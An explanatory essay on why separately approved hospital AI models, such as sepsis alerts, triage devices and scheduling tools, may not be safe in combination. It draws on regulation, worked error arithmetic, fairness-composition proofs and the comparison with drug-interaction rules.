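# When individually approved models combine into an unvalidated whole

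## How a single model is approved, and how many one hospital runs

A hospital model is software that turns data about a patient or a case into a score, label, text or recommendation. One model estimates the chance that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others mark suspicious scans, draft clinical notes or calculate how many nurses a ward needs. Regulators and hospitals mostly examine these models one at a time, checking whether each performs as claimed for one stated use. The same staff then use the models' outputs to care for the same patients. The models running together at one site are its deployed set, which can behave in ways that tests of the individual models did not cover. Much of the research on this problem concerns medicine, though banks, employers and software companies also combine models.

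*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, describes an ordinary night when a nurse gets a page at 2 a.m. because an early-warning model has flagged a ward patient for possible sepsis. The patient has no fever and looks well, and the model has by now raised three sepsis alerts in the shift. Someone has to decide within seconds whether to believe the alert.

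Sepsis alerts are only part of what such a nurse deals with. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) follow a nurse named Susan from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. An AI scheduling system has assigned her a shift she had asked not to work, and she could find nobody with the power to override it. While she is with a patient in Room 403, a "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, sends her to a patient in Room 412 who may fall. Later she checks AI-written chart summaries and AI-generated orders for mistakes. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

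Susan is fictional. Wells and Park based her day on the experiences of real nurses, and they drew their inventory of tools from focus groups, a workshop, and news and industry sources. The count of eight therefore illustrates what one shift can include and is not an average. It leaves out older point scores with fixed rules, such as the Braden scale for the risk of pressure sores.

The alert about Room 412 that interrupted the nurse in Room 403 may have been correct. If so, a test of the fall-alert system would count it as a success, but would not record that the patient in Room 403 lost the nurse for a while.

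### Three measures of accuracy

Most tests of a single model come down to a count of right and wrong flags. Suppose a sepsis model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis (the numbers are invented for the arithmetic):

| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No sepsis | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model doesn't flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. A nurse who answers the alerts mostly notices the positive predictive value. About seven in ten alerts are for patients without sepsis, even though specificity is 90%.

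Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and a share *p* of patients who have the condition,

PPV = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)).

On a ward where 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same model catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms. Its positive predictive value drops to about 7%, although the software hasn't changed. Models that report probabilities have the same weakness. Humpherys and Jones (2026) show this in *Accuracy Is Not Risk* with a hypothetical breast-imaging model. Its makers developed it where "probably benign" lesions outnumbered suspicious ones by 90 to 10, but a clinic uses it where the ratio is 60 to 40. When the model reports a 70% chance that a lesion is "probably benign", correcting for the clinic's mix of patients lowers the figure to 28%.

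A device's measured accuracy also depends on which patients are counted. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) study devices that flag scans suspected of showing an urgent condition so that radiologists read them sooner. They calculate a device's sensitivity and specificity only over the scans it processes. If a device looks for blocked brain arteries on scans taken with contrast dye, a patient with such a blockage who had only a plain scan does not count as a miss.

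### What the file for a cleared device contains

Clearance is a regulator's permission to market a device, given for one product and one stated use. In the United States, nearly all AI devices get it through the 510(k) procedure. The maker must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called its predicate. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, the two devices must have the same intended use, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new kind of question about safety and effectiveness. The other two routes are De Novo classification, for new devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate, and premarket approval, the most demanding route, for the highest-risk devices.

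A typical file begins with the intended use, which covers the patients, the type of scan or data, the finding, and what the user should do with the output. It then compares the product with the predicate. The predicate is usually the only other product discussed at length, and it serves as a benchmark. Whether one hospital would run both products at the same time is irrelevant to the comparison.

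The maker then measures stand-alone accuracy by running the software on past cases for which experts have settled the right answer, and reports sensitivity and specificity. For a triage device, the maker often also reports how long the software takes to process a scan and send its notification. Some makers also include a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software's output.

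The reader study matters because people can still make poor decisions with software that is accurate on its own. Abdelqader and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which doctors with access to a language model diagnosed no better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model alone did better than both groups. So even with one model and one doctor, the model's own score may not predict the result. A reader study can detect such effects, but only for a single product, under study conditions, with no other software competing for the reader's attention.

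Abdelqader and colleagues cite an analysis which found that most cleared AI devices rested on retrospective studies at a single site. They distinguish internal validation, on held-back data from the source that supplied the training data, from external validation, on patients and settings new to the model. Internal validation almost always overstates the model's performance, and good results at one external site don't guarantee good results at the next. Prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, are rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. IntuitionLabs notes that the public summaries omit most of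 what makers submit, so some files may contain stronger evidence than outsiders can see.

Clearance also applies to a particular version of the software. In September 2026 the FDA confirmed that four categories of radiology AI, including software that warns of urgent findings, must still go through 510(k) review. It rejected a request from the Australian company Harrison.ai to partially exempt makers that already held clearance for a related device and would monitor their products after sale. As the Taiwanese reporter 康 (2026) notes in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*, hospitals therefore need controls to ensure that the version in clinical use matches the version the FDA cleared. Makers can have a plan for specified updates approved in advance, and according to IntuitionLabs, about one in ten clearances in 2025 included one. These rules cover changes to the product itself, so a maker has nothing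 new to submit when a hospital installs another vendor's model on the same ward.

### Models that reach patients without clearance

Many models in daily use never go through this procedure. Some software is not legally a medical device. For some that is, the FDA exercises "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not expect the maker to apply for review or register the product. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) gives weight logging and medication reminders as examples. Risk scores built into the electronic record system, and models that a hospital's own staff build, also often reach the ward without a clearance file.

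Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey with usable answers from 2,203 US hospitals. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% used models from the developer of their record system, 68% used models from other companies, and 55% used their own models. The most common use of AI was ambient documentation, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, at 73% of hospitals. Ambient documentation uses generative AI. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, found no device using generative AI among those the FDA had authorized by September 2026. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate such devices (FDA, 2026).

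Without a clearance file, the main safeguard is local validation, the hospital's test of the model on its own patients. Staff can run the model over past records, or let it run in the background with its output hidden, and compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. Then they choose a threshold, the score above which the model raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alarms.

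In 2024, 82% of hospitals reported evaluating their predictive models for accuracy and 74% for bias, according to HIT Consultant's summary of federal survey figures. But a hospital could answer "yes" after a careful study or a brief look at a vendor's report, and Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* article on health-system leaders reports that validation methods vary widely. The Pittsburgh system UPMC has a platform for testing outside companies' models on de-identified patient data before they go live, while smaller hospitals may have nothing similar.

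A local test found serious weaknesses in the Epic Sepsis Model, which came with the record software of Epic, the largest US vendor, and ran in hundreds of hospitals. When researchers at a large academic center tested it on their own patients, as Abdelqader and colleagues recount, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50% if the scores were random. Alerts placed at random on 18% of stays would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, and the model caught about 33%. A flagged patient was therefore a little less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. Epic has since revised the model, but the original was already in wide use when this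 result appeared.

Hospitals withdraw models that fall short of their needs. In Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Depth over breadth’*, Mayo Clinic describes pulling its own record-summarizing tool after it fell short during wider rollout, and NYU Langone Health describes pulling a COVID-19 risk model that lost its relevance as the disease changed. Each hospital was judging a single tool by that tool's own record.

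### How many models run at once

Mesko counts 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list as of September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology. Of the total, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo classification and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA authorized 335 in 2025 alone. The list is incomplete. IntuitionLabs explains that the FDA compiles it by searching public documents for AI-related terms, so a device whose summary lacks them can be missing. Mastrianni and colleagues report more than 87 cleared AI-triage devices in late 2025. Most of those look for a single condition, so a radiology department that wants help with several urgent conditions will usually need several devices.

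These totals don't show how many models any one hospital runs, and no national count of that exists. The closest figures come from the survey that Richwine and colleagues used. It found that 81% of US hospitals had some form of AI in 2025, and that hospitals with at least one use reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses on the questionnaire. The survey counted types of use rather than models, so a hospital with one model for reading scans and a hospital with fifteen would tick the same box.

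Counts of actual software come from a few large health systems, each with many sites, whose leaders answered questions from Becker's Hospital Review:

| Health system | Reported number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NYU Langone Health | 120 | models running (153 more in development) |
| Mayo Clinic | 466 | algorithms deployed or in development |
| Advocate Health | over 100 | use cases at scale, across 69 hospitals |
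| Universal Health Services | over 50 | live applications; thousands if every site's installation or pilots count |
| UPMC | over 30 | live applications, across more than 40 hospitals |

The rows are not comparable, because no universal definition of a "use case" exists, as Advocate's chief AI officer told Becker's. Advocate's own imaging program could count as one use case or as 15, since it contains 15 FDA-cleared algorithms, all from one supplier. Dividing a health system's total by its number of hospitals doesn't give a count per hospital either, since one model may run in all of them and another in a single clinic. A typical US hospital with AI probably uses it for about nine purposes. A big health system may have a hundred or more models in operation, and even ten models make 45 possible pairs.

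### What the file for one model leaves out

Clearance files and local validation reports do not normally list the other models running during the test, unless a maker sells several products for use together. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated by comparing one model's flags with the correct answers. If two sepsis models each caught 80% of cases, their separate files would not show whether they missed the same patients or different ones.

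The file also doesn't record what other alerts the same staff were receiving. A stand-alone test involves no staff, and participants in a reader study aren't handling other alerts, such as a page about a fall in another room. A hospital could know the precise positive predictive value of its sepsis alert without knowing how many other alerts the nurse had received in the previous hour.

Any earlier effects of other models on the patients are also missing. The patient at 2 a.m. had no fever. Suppose an earlier alert from a different model had led a doctor to start antibiotics at ten. The sepsis model would then be scoring a patient partway through treatment, and if sepsis never developed, the hospital's records could show a false alarm. In one of their examples, Humpherys and Jones say that the risk figures describe patients under usual care and hold only as long as the AI's output does not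 change that care.

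## Why approval of each model does not carry over to the set

A hospital that has approved ten models one at a time might assume that it has approved the ten together. The case against that assumption has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A validation result holds for the conditions of the test.
2. Those conditions include the other models running at the time.
3. Adding a model changes the conditions for the models already there.
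4. So separate approvals do not establish that the deployed set is safe.

The conclusion is only about evidence. A set may be perfectly safe even though nobody has shown it.

### The three premises

Validation is evidence that a model performs as claimed under stated conditions, so the first premise is true by definition, but it still has practical consequences. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) deals with models that predict well partly because the record already contains clues to what clinicians suspect. An order for a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, could be one such clue. The same model may do worse earlier in the illness, before anyone suspects anything, when a warning would help most.

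The second premise depends on what counts as a condition. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA, says that the effectiveness of a sepsis alert may depend on the type of hospital, on how staff fit the alert into their work, and on competing activities and priorities. A second alert is a competing activity, so other models count as conditions wherever they can affect the result.

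The third premise is the empirical one, and it may fail. A new model on a ward may change nothing for the others, or too little to matter, but it can also change a great deal. Suppose a sepsis alert leads a doctor to order a blood culture, and a second model, which predicts transfers to intensive care, treats such orders as a sign of danger. The second model's score rises although the patient is no sicker and the model's software has not changed. Models can also interfere with each other by adding to each other's false alarms, missing the same patients, using up staff attention, reordering a shared queue, giving conflicting advice, changing the outcomes that other models learn from, or passing errors to models that use their output.

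Developers seldom check how often any of this happens. Axios (2026) reported that most health AI tools with advertised accuracy above 90% had been tested only in isolation, and that an analysis by the Korean AI scientist Kwansub Yun suggests they become less reliable together. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in research on AI ethics. Of the 791 measures of qualities such as fairness and privacy that it collected from 257 papers, 57% assessed the model and 43% its output (some assessed both), and few took account of how the parts of a system affect one another. The paper also points out that safety engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system, because harm can occur even when every component works as intended.

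### The definition of interaction

Let *H* be the expected harm over a fixed period, for instance the number of serious injuries a year on one ward. The interaction of models A and B is

*I*(A,B) = *H*(A,B) − *H*(A) − *H*(B) + *H*(neither).

*H*(A,B) is the harm with both models running, *H*(A) and *H*(B) are the harm with only A or only B running, and *H*(neither) is the harm with neither running. The formula compares the pair's effect on harm with the sum of the two models' separate effects.

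Suppose the ward has 100 injuries a year with neither model and 90 with either one alone. Each model prevents 10, so if the effects added up, the ward would have 80 injuries with both. The table shows some other possibilities.

| Injuries with both models | Interaction | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | −5 | Each model makes the other more useful |
| 80 | 0 | The effects add up |
| 87 | +7 | The benefits overlap, but two models are still better than one |
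| 95 | +15 | The pair is worse than either model alone |
| 102 | +22 | The pair is worse than no model |

With 87 injuries, the two models are probably preventing some of the same ones. A hospital that already has A prevents 3 more injuries by adding B, rather than the 10 it would expect from B's own trial. Adding B could still be worth the money.

If the ward has 102 injuries with both models running, it has two more than it had with neither. Both approvals were still correct, because each model prevents 10 injuries when it runs alone, and repeating either trial would confirm that.

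Adding B to A does net harm when the interaction exceeds B's separate benefit, here 10. Using both is worse than using neither when the interaction exceeds the sum of their separate benefits, here 20. A small positive interaction does not necessarily indicate a problem. If each model prevents a tenth of whatever injuries remain, the pair leaves 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 injuries. The interaction is then +1 because the second model has fewer injuries left to prevent.

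Separate trials can provide at most three of the four numbers, and usually provide fewer, because *H*(A,B) requires evidence about the two models together. Angus and colleagues note that clearance does not necessarily require a maker to show better outcomes for patients, and Lunde found that such evidence is rare, so even *H*(A) is unknown for many hospital models. It can't be inferred from a model's accuracy either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes cases in which a model still predicts well after deployment, but the changes in treatment it prompts leave patients worse off.

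### When separate approval is enough

The interaction is exactly zero when the total harm splits into two parts, one that depends only on whether A is running and another that depends only on B. Write the total as *f* + *g*, with *f*₁ and *g*₁ for the harm when the relevant model is on, and *f*₀ and *g*₀ for when it is off. Then

*I*(A,B) = (*f*₁ + *g*₁) − (*f*₁ + *g*₀) − (*f*₀ + *g*₁) + (*f*₀ + *g*₀) = 0.

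In a hospital, the split holds if the two models have none of these in common:

- patients, so that nobody's care depends on both models
- staff, so that nobody has to respond to the output of both
- a queue, whether for a radiologist, a scanner or a bed
- data, so that neither model reads or learns from records that the other has altered
- treatments, so that neither changes the supply or use of a treatment that matters to the other's patients

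For such a pair, two sound approvals are as good as a joint one. Software that checks retinal photographs in a diabetes clinic and a model that reads head scans at another hospital in the same health system come close to meeting all five conditions. They don't quite meet the first, because some people with diabetes will have strokes. But the retinal result would hardly change how anyone reads the head scan, so the interaction should still be close to zero. The five conditions are stricter than necessary. For example, two alerts can go to the same nurse without loss if the nurse has time for both.

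Administrative software can affect clinical care even when it looks separate from it. Angus and colleagues give the example of AI that schedules operating rooms, which could greatly affect access to urgent surgery, although no rule requires anyone to evaluate that effect. A diagnostic model that correctly marks a patient as urgent does less good if the scheduling software has already filled the operating room.

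### A proof about fairness

Two formal results show that the whole does not always pass when each part passes. The older one, from *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018), concerns individual fairness, the standard that people who are similar for a given task should have similar chances of a good outcome. If *D*(*u*,*v*) is the distance between persons *u* and *v* for the task, and *p* is each person's chance of being selected, a fair system keeps |*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| no larger than *D*(*u*,*v*). Two equally qualified people have distance zero, so they must have equal chances.

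Their main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. An employer and a seller of household goods each decide whether to bid for a visitor, and the seller wins whenever both bid. Take two visitors, Ana and Beth, who are equally qualified for the job. Ana has just had a baby and is much likelier to buy household goods. (The percentages are invented.)

| | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the seller bids | 50% | 10% |
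| Chance that the employer bids | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of seeing the job advertisement | 50% × 80% = 40% | 90% × 80% = 72% |

The employer treats the two women identically. The seller treats them differently, but they differ as customers, so the seller is fair by the standard for its own task. Ana still has a much smaller chance than the other woman of hearing about the job. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, except in trivial cases, any two tasks allow such a failure. Whatever rule decides the winner when both advertisers bid, some bidding strategies are fair separately but unfair in competition. As evidence that the problem also occurs in practice, they cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an advertisement intended to be gender-neutral, which reached men and women unevenly because the attention of some groups was in higher demand.

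Correcting one part may not help. If the employer notices that its advertisement is reaching too few women and bids more for all of them, it can reach more women without children while the seller still outbids it for new mothers. The employer's figures for men and women then look balanced, but new mothers still don't see the advertisement.

Changing the whole system does work. The page can first pick one advertiser at random and then let only that advertiser decide. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Ana and Beth each have a 40% chance of seeing the job advertisement. But more slots stay empty, since Beth's chance of seeing any advertisement falls from 82% to 45%.

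Averages can mislead in the same way. In another of their examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance. In a second group, half the people have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second are accepted at least once. A test of one round would have found the groups equal.

Dwork and Ilvento also show that unfair components can combine into a fair system, so a failed test of one component doesn't prove that the system is unfair. Engineers have been slow to take composition into account. According to *Practical Compositional Fairness* (2019), nearly all research on training for fairness had assumed that a system has a single model, although recommender systems combine several.

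A nurse is a little like the advertising slot on the page, because the nurse can attend to only one patient at a time. But the losing advertisement is not shown, whereas the nurse can go to the second patient ten minutes later. Also, the advertisers compete for one visitor, while on the ward two patients compete for one nurse. The theorem concerns unequal chances, which do not necessarily mean injuries. It proves that failing combinations exist but does not estimate how many hospitals have one.

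### A proof about forbidden capabilities

The newer result concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using software tools. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents each agent as a set of capabilities and adds rules by which some capabilities make others available. A rule can require several capabilities at once. Applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears gives a list of everything the agent can reach. The agent is safe if nothing on that list is forbidden.

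The proof needs three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ can't use the rule, so it is safe. Two agents that pool these capabilities can use the rule and reach *f*. For instance, if one agent can look up patients' diagnoses and another can post on a public website, they can publish a diagnosis together, but neither can do so alone.

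Spera deliberately made the counterexample as small as possible, and acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of problem for decades. The paper usefully explains where the failure comes from. Combining safe agents would always give a safe group if every rule needed only one capability, but rules that need two or more are common in practice. Of 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one such rule. These were ordinary dependencies, like needing both a fare and a visa check before booking a flight, so the figure isn't a rate of dangerous combinations. Spera also has a commercial interest, because the paper describes methods under a provisional patent and Spera works for the software company Minerva CQ.

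The result is directly relevant to a hospital that lets agents read records, send messages and place orders, because checking each agent's permissions separately could miss what two of them can do together. It fits risk scores and alerts much less well. A capability in Spera's model is either available or not, so the model cannot represent a false-alarm rate or a delay. Someone also has to list all the capabilities and rules in advance.

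In Spera's model, adding a capability can never make an unsafe group safe, but hospitals add components for that purpose, such as a second model that catches cases the first one misses. The definition of interaction allows for this because *I*(A,B) can be negative. Neither theorem can provide the missing value of *H*(A,B) for a real ward.

### Clinicians who weigh the advice

One objection is that clinicians routinely combine advice. A patient with heart failure and kidney disease may have a cardiologist, a kidney specialist and a surgeon, and the doctor in charge weighs their recommendations. Nobody tests every combination of specialists first. If clinicians treat models as additional advisers, the interaction might be small or even negative.

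That could be true, but it is a prediction about the size of *I*(A,B) and needs evidence. The evidence so far is mixed and mostly concerns a single AI adviser. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI assistance substantially improved the diagnostic accuracy of doctors who consulted it during or after their own reasoning. With its help, five junior specialists reached between 47% and 50% accuracy on both common and rare diseases. However, some doctors gave up a correct diagnosis for an incorrect suggestion.

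Training seems to matter a good deal. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* contrasts the trial in which a language model did not improve doctors' diagnoses with one by Everett and colleagues, in which accuracy improved markedly. Clinicians in the Everett trial had specific training and consulted the AI at a planned point, before or after forming their own view. So clinicians can integrate a model's advice well under some arrangements, but that doesn't show they can do so with eight models at once while a patient is waiting.

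A clinician also catches some errors better than others. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a clinician and a language model protect each other to the extent that they make mistakes on different cases, and that both may get a hard or ambiguous case wrong. Errors that look independent when researchers test the two separately may stop being independent once the clinician has seen the model's answer.

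The comparison with specialists fails in two ways. First, specialists can read each other's notes and talk to each other, so the cardiologist usually knows what the kidney specialist has started. A typical risk score takes a fixed list of inputs and can't answer questions about other scores. Second, clinicians can't weigh a model's advice if they don't know about it. If a model has moved a scan down the reading list, the doctor waiting for the result may never find out.

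### Whether most pairs interact

Another objection is that interactions are possible but probably not common. The best evidence for this comes from technology companies, some of which run thousands of experiments a year to test product changes on overlapping groups of users. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) cites recent studies suggesting that most interactions between such experiments are small, and concludes that screening every pair may not be worthwhile.

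This is good reason to expect that many pairs of hospital models also have interactions near zero. But a hospital's pairs may not resemble a website's. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* separates interactions from "collisions", in which two simultaneous changes break the product for the user. Companies prevent collisions by giving the two changes to different users or running them one after the other. The finding of near-zero interactions therefore applies to experiments that companies already consider safe to run together. Hospitals often have no similar step to prevent collisions when they install a second alert on a ward.

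Website experiments also usually assign users at random, so most users get an arbitrary mixture of changes. Hospital models tend to overlap on the sickest patients, who are likely to set off the sepsis, deterioration and fall alerts on the same night, and the same few nurses have to respond to them all. Most pairs of models could be harmless on average while the few harmful pairs affect the patients least able to withstand a mistake.

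The objection is right that a hospital need not test every model with every other. Staff can check each pair against the five conditions above, set aside pairs whose models share nothing important, and concentrate on the rest. But approval of each model still does not carry over to the set, because staff have to look beyond the separate approvals to find out which pairs are harmless.

### The comparison with medicines

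Medicine is the most familiar precedent. Regulators approve most drugs one at a time, doctors prescribe several together, and the medical system still functions. The same practice might therefore seem acceptable for software.

But regulators already ask about other drugs when they review a single drug. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA both use guidance from the International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns drug rules between countries. The FDA announced its final version, *M12 Drug Interaction Studies* (2024), in August 2024, and EMA's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024) took effect on November 30, 2024. Under the guideline, a maker should investigate how a new drug affects other drugs and how they affect it.

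Laboratory experiments first show which enzymes break a drug down, which proteins carry it in and out of cells, and whether the drug blocks or boosts any of them. If these results suggest a risk, the drug's maker studies the combination in people. The findings then inform advice to doctors, such as to lower a dose. Until the maker has enough information, it may have to exclude patients who take certain other drugs from its trials. New information after approval can lead to further studies.

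Drug makers don't have to test every possible pair of drugs, because the same few enzymes process many of them. A maker can test its drug with an "index" drug, whose effect on a particular enzyme is well known, and use the result to predict how other drugs with that effect will interact with its own. Hospital models also have things in common, such as nurses' time and the order of a queue, that might one day make similar predictions possible. But nobody has yet established how much of a nurse's attention a standard alert takes, whereas pharmacologists know how strongly an index drug blocks an enzyme.

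Other checks come at the bedside:

| | Medicines | Hospital models |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | The maker studies effects on and from other drugs | The file normally covers one product |
| Record of the combination | A medication list for each patient | At best, an inventory for the hospital |
| Check when adding one more | Prescribing software and a pharmacist compare it with the list | Staff usually test the new model alone |
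| Guides to risky combinations | Published lists, such as the Beers criteria for older patients | No established equivalent |

Angus and colleagues draw a similar contrast, writing that AI tools lack the consensus and structure that exist for evaluating and monitoring drugs. They also quote Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, who, speaking of individual AI algorithms, said he did not believe any US health system could validate one in clinical use.

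Even with these checks, the system for drugs is far from complete. The EMA guideline covers only how one drug changes the amount of another in the body. It leaves out cases where two drugs act on the same function, as when two sedatives together slow a patient's breathing. Interactions remain a common clinical problem and sometimes put people in hospital. According to *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, clinicians long relied on their own memory and judgement to track interactions, and this gets harder as patients collect prescriptions from different specialists.

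Hospital models are easier to stop than drugs, because a hospital can switch a model off at once, while a drug may stay in the body for days. But staff first have to suspect that the combination is causing a problem, and they may have little reason to when each model still meets its own targets.

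## False alarms that add up and misses that coincide

The separate accuracy figures of two models do not determine their combined error rate. If each model wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, the share flagged by at least one of them could be anywhere from 5% to 10%, depending on how often they flag the same patients. This overlap matters even if neither model affects the other.

### Ten models with few false alarms each

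If ten models, each with a specificity of 95%, are run on 1,000 patients who have none of the ten conditions, each model flags 50 patients, for a total of 500 false alarms. If the errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one model doesn't change the chance of one from another, about 60% of the patients (0.95¹⁰) get no false alarms and about 40% get at least one.

| Where the false alarms fall | Patients with at least one | Total false alarms | Alarms per flagged patient |
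|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same patients | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| Independently | 401 | 500 | 1.2 |
| Never twice on one patient | 500 | 500 | 1 |

Every row has 500 false alarms in total, and only the number of patients they are spread across changes. A nurse may settle ten false alarms about one patient in a single visit, whereas 500 patients with one alarm each need 500 visits. But ten alarms about one healthy patient can look very convincing, and that patient may get antibiotics and a scan they didn't need.

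Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because hospital models tend to use the same measurements. Pain can speed up the heart, and several models may treat a fast heart rate as a sign of danger. Their false alarms would then cluster on the same patients, and the share with at least one would be below 40%. The separate specificities guarantee only that this share is at least the highest single false-alarm rate and at most the sum of the rates. Here that range is 5% to 50%, which is too wide for planning how many nurses a ward needs.

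### Two models that miss the same patients

When two models' errors are correlated, their false alarms fall on fewer healthy patients, but more sick patients get no alarm from either model. Suppose each model misses 10% of sepsis cases. If their misses are independent, 1% of cases (10% of 10%) get no alarm. If they miss the same patients, that figure rises to 10%, and the second model catches no case that the first missed.

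For miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between the misses, the share of cases that both models miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If each model misses 10% of cases, the chance that both miss a case is 1% plus 9% times *ρ*, or 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5. A hospital that assumed independence would expect the second model to catch nine of every ten cases the first missed, but at this correlation the model would catch between four and five.

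The same arithmetic can work in a hospital's favor. Take the invented sepsis model from the opening section, which had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on a group of 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis. The hospital adds a second model with the same sensitivity and specificity. The table assumes the correlation is the same among patients with and without sepsis.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
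|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases that both models miss | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Patients without sepsis whom at least one model flags | 181 | 138 | 95 |
| Sepsis cases that both models flag | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| Patients without sepsis whom both models flag | 10 | 52 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value when both flag | 77% | 41% | 30% |

If the two models' errors are independent, staff who respond to an alert from either model find 48 of the 50 cases, but they get almost twice as many false alarms as one model produces. Staff who respond only when both models agree miss 18 cases, rather than the 10 that one model misses, but about three in four of the patients they go to see have sepsis, compared with three in ten for one model. Either rule could suit a particular ward. If the errors are identical, both rules give the same results as one model alone. A doctor who sees two alerts for one patient can't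 tell from the alerts alone which column applies, or therefore whether the second alert is new evidence.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A single model can produce a heavy load of alerts on its own. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. It had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The University of Michigan's local test in 2021, described in the opening section, exposed the model's weaknesses. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis during the rest of the stay. Even if staff looked only at each patient's first alert, they would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

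Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, well above the 0.63 found in the Michigan test. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and they removed scores for patients whose clinicians had already acted. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition and wasn't wrong.

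The hospital's clinicians were already detecting sepsis themselves. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but clinicians had given all but 183 of those 843 timely antibiotics anyway. The model's alerts could have prevented late treatment in at most 7% of sepsis cases, because most of the patients it caught were also caught by the staff.

These figures no longer describe the current product. Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the original version, running silently on the same patients, managed 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26% for the new version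 and between 7% and 14% for the old one. The new version is clearly better, though at least three-quarters or so of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis. (Because both versions scored the same patients, the study's records could also reveal how many cases both versions missed.)

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how researchers count them. The software calculates a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system in two ways. Using only the highest relevant score from each hospitalization, they found an area under the curve of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. They then went through each stay hour by hour, taking the highest score of the previous two hours and checking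 whether sepsis began in the next eight. This gave an area under the curve of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

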